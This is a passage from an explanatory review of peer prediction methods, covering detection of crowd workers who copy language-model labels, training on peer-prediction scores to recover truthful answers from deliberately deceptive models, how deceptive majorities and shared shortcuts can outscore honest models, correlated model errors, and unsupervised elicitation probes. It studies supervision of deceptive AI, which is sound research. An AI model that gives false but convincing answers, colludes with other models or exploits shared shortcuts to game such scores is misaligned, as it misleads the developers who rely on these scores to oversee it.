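- Bob also judges another 10% toxic. They match on 90% of shared comments and 62% of different ones, so they score 0.28 if they are honest.
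- The labels that Alice and Bob each get from a model are "toxic" for every comment they both judge toxic. For the extra 10%, Bob gets "not toxic."
- If each of them reports "toxic" only when their own judgment and the model's label are both "toxic," Bob drops the extra 10%. They now match on every shared comment and 68% of different ones, so they score 0.32.

Blending helps here because Bob can use the model's labels to identify which of his judgments Alice does not share. In the general version, the gain is four times the square of the relationship left between the two workers' model labels, which is 0.1 in this case.

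The construction is flawed because Bob's judgment and the label he gets from a model are related directly, while Zhang and colleagues assume that a worker's judgment and label are related only through the right answer. But blending can also score higher than honest reporting when the two are unrelated. Suppose that each worker judges 80% of the comments in a group toxic, and that any two workers both do so for 74%. Each worker gets the label "toxic" from a model for 90% of the comments, and any two workers both get it for 86%. Honest workers score 0.20 and copiers 0.10, so the weak condition holds, but workers who report "toxic" only when their judgment and label are both "toxic" score 0.24.

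Zhang and colleagues consider blending impractical and closer to malice than to laziness, but workers can blend with good intentions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels, some after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but annotators adopted many of them, and their labels shifted toward the model's. On Prolific, 40% of the assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, so workers seem to consult it about particular questions. A worker who asks only when unsure has already looked at the task, and the weak condition does not cover her.

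### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers had labeled each of 3,459 social media comments on political news from August 2021 as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary workers and two experts recruited on Prolific had compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Five language models each labeled everything three times to provide labels for two copiers and the organizer.

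The strong conditions generally failed. Even when all the labels came from the same model, sorting by one set reduced the relationship between the others and the human labels but did not remove it. The weak condition did much better. When the organizer and both copiers used the same model, two people shared more information than two copiers in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question. The table gives the mutual information left after sorting for two of the four questions:

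| Model | Preferences, two copiers | Preferences, two people | Toxicity, two copiers | Toxicity, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.226 | 0.267 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.104 | 0.199 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.235 | 0.286 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.248 | 0.284 | 0.067 | 0.217 |

The only failure was GPT-4 on the preference data. The figures for people vary by model because the researchers sorted the tasks by each model's labels.

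They then replaced some of the workers with three kinds of simulated cheaters, with each kind making up at most 20% of the workers. One kind copied a model's labels, one answered at random, and one gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The researchers treated the remaining workers' labels as careful work, though they concede that some of these workers may have cheated too.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates workers from cheaters. It is the probability that a randomly chosen worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the average AUC over many mixtures of cheaters when the copiers used GPT-4, with the 10th percentile in parentheses.

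| Labels | Correlated Agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels | Dawid and Skene's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.89 (0.82) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.79) |
| Preferences | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.41) |

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each worker's error rates until the two are consistent with each other. It doesn't use a model's labels. On the preference data, both this method and ordinary Correlated Agreement sometimes ranked cheaters above honest workers, while the conditioned score rarely did.

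The conditioned score improved greatly on the preference data only when copiers used GPT-4. When they used any of the other four models, Dawid and Skene's method did as well as the conditioned score or better, averaging 0.92 to 0.97 against 0.91 to 0.93. On the comments, the conditioned score beat Correlated Agreement by 0.06 to 0.18 with those four models, except with GPT-3.5 on hatefulness, where it was 0.01 behind.

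The method helped most in the one case where the weak condition failed. This is probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd, so the method mostly compared them with people. After sorting, GPT-4's labels shared less information with a person's labels than two people's labels shared with each other. In a crowd made up mostly of copiers, the same score would reward copying more than careful work.

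An AUC of 0.85 is also a weak basis for refusing to pay anyone, since a random cheater would outscore a random honest worker 15% of the time. If 1% of a crowd cheated and the organizer rejected the 5% with the lowest scores, at least four out of five rejected workers would be honest.

The organizer does not need a model's label for every task. In tests with 15% copiers, labeling half the tasks was enough to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement in every case except hatefulness with GPT-3.5, and labeling 20% was sometimes enough. This saves little, because the model does the labeling. A bigger practical problem is that the simulated copiers gave the model the same instructions as the organizer did, whereas real workers would write their own.

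Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on reviews of 500 papers from ICLR 2024. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 ratings, such as whether it praised or criticized the experiments, and the researchers removed the part each review shared with a machine-written review of the same paper. This detected copied reviews better than plain similarity did, but the method's guarantees do not cover this use.

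### Labels from newer models

The models in these tests are old, and three of the five are small. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared human coders with 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. They took 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from published political science research, such as whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled the texts themselves, following the same written rules as the models.

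They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between two coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between a coder and a model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 between coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between a coder and a model. These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, which did worse and is one of the models Zhang and colleagues used.

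Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts from each task, half of them chosen because the models disagreed. On these texts, alpha averaged 0.20 between a crowd worker and a coder and 0.33 between a model and a coder. So a crowd worker paid for matching careful people would probably earn more by copying a model than by doing her best on her own.

This does not settle whether the weak condition still holds, because the condition concerns the agreement that remains after sorting by a model's label. If a model's labels were interchangeable with careful human labels, the condition would fail. Any pair of labels, whether both careful, both copied, or one of each, would share the same amount of information after sorting, and copying would take less effort.

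Agreement on individual texts gives a better idea of how close current models are to this. In two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues compared 10 texts on which the models agreed most with 10 on which they agreed least:

| Pair | Agreement, easy texts | Agreement, contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders | 93% | 60% |
| A coder and a model | 96% | 58% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

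On the easy texts, the coders almost always gave the models' label, so that label explains nearly all of their agreement. Most of the reward for careful work would have to come from the contested texts, where two coders agreed only three percentage points more often than two models. With so few texts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

However, these figures compare different models, and a crowd that copied a single model might be easier to detect. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on every text, at a setting that makes the output more random. Gemma 3 27B changed its label at least once on 1% of the texts that the coders agreed about and 2% of those they disagreed about. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the shares were 11% and 41%. If workers copy a model as stable as Gemma, the organizer's labels will nearly always match theirs, and sorting will remove almost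 all of their agreement. Careful workers then need only a little agreement of their own to score higher. But rewording the instructions also changed the models' labels, so this advantage would shrink if the workers who copy a model wrote their own instructions.

Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' measurements with current models. It would be most informative to start with the preference data, because GPT-4 already violated the condition there.

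### When a model's labels are as good as careful ones

An organizer has much less reason to hire a crowd to apply a written rule to texts if a model can do it as well as careful coders. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality alone. They suggest that researchers label the texts with several models and have people concentrate on the ones where the models disagree. The organizer could then also limit peer prediction payments to those texts, since careful workers have more to add there.

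If the organizer wants to know what people think or like, a model's label cannot substitute for a person's, even if the two are indistinguishable. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could replace one member of a group of raters without noticeably changing how much the group agreed. The model could do this for film ratings but not for judgments of whether political statements were accurate. If people seldom agree about films, a model can pass this test without knowing anyone's taste, by agreeing with them equally seldom. The conditioned score has a related limit. It pays workers for opinions they share with each other but not with the model, so a worker with honest but unusual tastes would earn about as little as one who copies the model.

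The score can also reward mistakes if models become clearly better than people at a task. Zhang and colleagues warn that the agreement left between workers might then come from mistakes they share. For example, if many people believe a myth but the model labels the affected questions correctly, workers who repeat the myth will match each other on those questions and earn more than workers who know better.

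An organizer can look for signs of copying other than the labels, but these have limits too. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29% gave poor answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many studies, since a few people do most of the copying. In their data, excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the overall share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if the platform could have identified those workers in advance.

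## Language models scored on how well they predict each other

Developers usually train a language model on judgments of its answers. But on hard questions, people and models weaker than the one being trained may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing false one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes peer prediction instead. Several models answer the same question, and the method scores each answer by how much it helps another model, often a much smaller one, predict the other answers. In the paper's tests, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones as long as most of the models were honest. When half or more were deceptive, the result depended on which model made the predictions.

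### Scoring an answer

Qiu and colleagues call the model that makes the predictions the expert. It estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) twice, with and without seeing another model's answer (the source):

Source's score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Each model takes its turn as the source, and its score is the total over all targets and experts.

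The formula has the same form as GEM, the score for written reviews. The expert receives the question both times, so a model does not raise its score by repeating it, just as a reviewer does not raise their GEM-S score by repeating the abstract. The expert also receives both models' answers to three earlier questions, which give it some information about how the target tends to answer.

As in Kong and Schoenebeck's model of graders, the idea is that those who know more can predict those who know less, but not the other way round, so an informed answer should help the expert more. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the steps of an argument affect the score much more than its conclusion.

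### Training on the scores

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the right answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. The training had four steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of the original model answered the questions. One copy had instructions to give false but convincing answers.
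3. SmolLM-135M, an expert with only 135 million parameters, scored the answers.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question formed a pair. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers had a judge model rate each answer from 1 to 10 and built the pairs from its ratings. Training on those pairs worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge about 50 times the size of the expert.

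The scores also separated honest from deceptive models better when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues report that a judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They argue that a small expert cannot work out the answer itself, so an honest source greatly improves its prediction and a false one greatly worsens it.

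Their other tests show a less tidy pattern. In one, an expert scored an honest and a deceptive version of the same model. The honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. One of the best results came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and a model with 1.5 billion, the reverse of the size gap that is supposed to help. Another test measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct:

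| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers scored lower than wrong ones on average, probably because a large expert can predict the usual answer to an easy question without help, so the source adds little. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When they averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall, about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

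They recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best. A developer would therefore still need some tasks with trusted answers, and those tasks would have to resemble the real one because the results vary so much by subject.

### One personal answer per question

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. In the proof, each model has one "personal answer" to each question, drawn from a distribution that all the models and experts know. A model can report this answer or replace it with another, but the replacement can depend only on the personal answer. Like the proofs about human graders, this one assumes one signal per task and relies on the data processing inequality. It does not cover a model that can produce two different answers to the same question.

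A language model might work through a problem or give whatever answer similar questions usually have. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, each right half the time. A model that works through the problem is right 80% of the time, and such models make their mistakes independently. The shortcut gives the right answer 70% of the time, and it gives every model the same one. The expert cannot predict the answer from the question, but it knows how often each pair of models agrees. With natural logarithms, these are the average scores in a group of four models:

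| Models that take the shortcut | Score of a careful model | Score of a shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – |
| One | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Two | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.09 | 1.42 |
| All four | – | 2.08 |

Once two of the four models take the shortcut, it scores higher than careful work, so training on the highest-scoring answers would reinforce it. When all four take it, they score about ten times as high as four careful models.

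The reward shrinks if the expert can predict the shortcut from the question alone, because the source's answer then adds little. Larger experts should be better at predicting it. So the small experts that were best at exposing false answers may also be the worst at discounting shortcuts that larger models share. Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

The paper's second theorem drops the assumption that all the models share the same beliefs, but it needs many models. Suppose the questions have four options and every model gives each option at least a 1% chance. To keep the possible gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7,500 models that answer and 7,500 experts. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer might be enough, but the training experiment had only four models and one expert.

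### When most of the models are deceptive

The theorems cover only the case where a single model deviates alone. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open question and report some first results in an appendix. They had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions and made one, two or three of them deceptive.

With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive model among the four scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

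The researchers also calculated how each model's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. With the small expert, a model in any group scored higher on average by being honest, even when it was surrounded by three deceptive models. This is encouraging because a deceptive group would not be in equilibrium. But their training method compares answers from different models, so it depends on which model scores highest in the group. If most of the models were deceptive, a developer who used the larger expert would be training on false answers.

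These tests probably understate the problem, since the deceptive models did not coordinate. Each was told to give false answers, but not which ones. They may have done well as a majority because copies of one model tend to choose the same false answers and argue for them in the same way. A group that used a fixed rule, such as always defending the first option, would presumably be easier to predict.

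An answer's similarity to the majority's does not fully explain its score, at least when the expert is small. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive models from different developers, and small experts still did best. They found the same pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

### Mistakes that models share without agreeing to

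Language models can give the same wrong answer without coordinating. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

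Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The number of independent judges that a group is worth is

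n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

where n is the number of judges. By this measure the three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5.

Shared mistakes matter less when models are nearly always right, because they mostly agree on correct answers. On a second dataset, which covered the safety of responses, the same three models were right only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60. Peer prediction would often reward them there for giving the same wrong answer. Mixing strong and weak models may help, since the errors of frontier and open models correlated at only 0.07. However, on the first dataset a majority vote of the three frontier models was slightly more accurate than a vote of the mixed group.

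It is harder to tell whether shared shortcuts cause these shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Their errors were so similar that 30 answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Similar training text could explain this, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. Models from the same family did not clearly share more errors than models from different families.

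In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers traced four of these mistakes to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied. For example, the models all reported an enthalpy of formation per mole, which is the usual way to state it but not what the question required. These conventions are shortcuts like grading by essay length, because the models arrive at them separately and agree perfectly. The four models made no unanimous mistakes on 530 mathematics problems, so such conventions may matter much more in some subjects than in others.

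In a smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all got the same 6 of 46 GPQA questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were typically confident in the wrong answers they shared.

### Limiting what agreement can earn

Qiu and colleagues' score estimates Shannon's mutual information, which has no upper limit when there are many possible answers. Robertson and Koyejo argue for total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. They prove how much information an organizer can safely claim to have found in N pairs of reports if she knows nothing about how the reports are distributed:

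- Shannon information: at most log(2kN²)
- Total variation: at most 1 − 1/(2kN²)

A larger k makes the limit looser but more certain to hold. With 100 pairs and k = 20, the limit for Shannon information is 12.9, and two detailed reviews of the same paper could well share more than that. Raising the limit by one unit takes about 1.65 times as many pairs. For total variation, the limit is already almost 1. The limits differ because nearly every long text appears only once in a small sample, so the organizer cannot distinguish a distribution over thousands of texts from one over billions, although their Shannon information can be very different.

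Robertson and Koyejo estimate total variation by asking a language model whether two responses come from the same source. The score is the share of related pairs that the model labels as related, minus the share of unrelated pairs that it labels as related. This is the bonus-penalty score, with the model's label in place of a match between grades.

They inserted short codes into summaries of Reddit posts, and also tried changing capital letters, adding format tags and padding the text with a row of X's. On unaltered summaries, their score ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair with one lazy or misleading summary 77% of the time. With the changes it did so 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% for the GEM-style score. The two scores used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the information measure.

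An upper limit on scores reduces the reward for a shared shortcut without removing it. In the running example, graders who report essay length score 2.8 times as high as honest graders under the bonus-penalty score, and about ten times as high under Shannon information. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that limiting scores does not stop people from manipulating rankings. Their guarantee covers only changes to a model's own signal, made without shared randomness, so it does not cover a group that uses a common rule.

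In their results on conference reviews, reviews by people scored 0.82 on average, while GPT-4o-mini's scored 0.90 when faithful and 0.89 even when it was instructed to make little effort. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the other reviews in the comparison, so the human reviewers probably scored lower because they wrote about different things from the model.

### Rewarding consistency without labels

Some researchers have applied a similar idea to a single model, looking for answers that fit together instead of answers that match other models'. One early method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small classifier called a probe on the model's internal activity. The probe reads each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no," and gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training minimizes

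[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe is certain. Researchers hoped that few features besides truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can use any yes-or-no feature to bring both the consistency and confidence terms of the contrast-consistent search loss to zero. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 whenever a question has an even number of letters, and do the opposite otherwise. Graders who go by the letters in an essay's title create the same problem. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one the training finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the model.

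Farquhar and colleagues tested which features the training finds by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Probes that had detected whether a review was positive now did no better than chance, and many detected the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the text said that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion.

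Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this with a stronger requirement, which they call mutual predictability. A model labels a set of examples, and each label should be easy to predict from all the others:

Mutual predictability = sum over examples of log P(label | example, all other labeled examples)

A model could score well by giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and also B better than A. Their algorithm starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

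Training on the model's own labels worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. Accuracy was 90.9% versus 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions, and 77.0% versus 78.1% on checking mathematical solutions. The method reached 68.0% on choosing the more helpful and harmless response, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. It matched one trained with human labels on average, but did worse on mathematics and code.

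The penalty for contradictions rules out constant labels, but not a rule such as "the longer response is better." That rule never contradicts itself, and a model can easily infer it from examples. Accuracy on the helpfulness task would not necessarily reveal the problem, because the correct labels came from a majority vote of four people, who may also favor longer responses. Wen and colleagues showed that the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

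Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well methods work when a feature other than truth is prominent. In place of Wen and colleagues' algorithm, they included a method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about equally accurate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

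They also used public statements, some by politicians, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. Combining many probes helped here, but not reliably in other cases.

Canavan and colleagues also gave a probe the right answers to an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping it would then recognize truth in harder tasks. On the public statements, this probe also followed political leaning. Developers may therefore need trusted answers from the task itself, and without them would not notice that the labels were tracking something other than truth.
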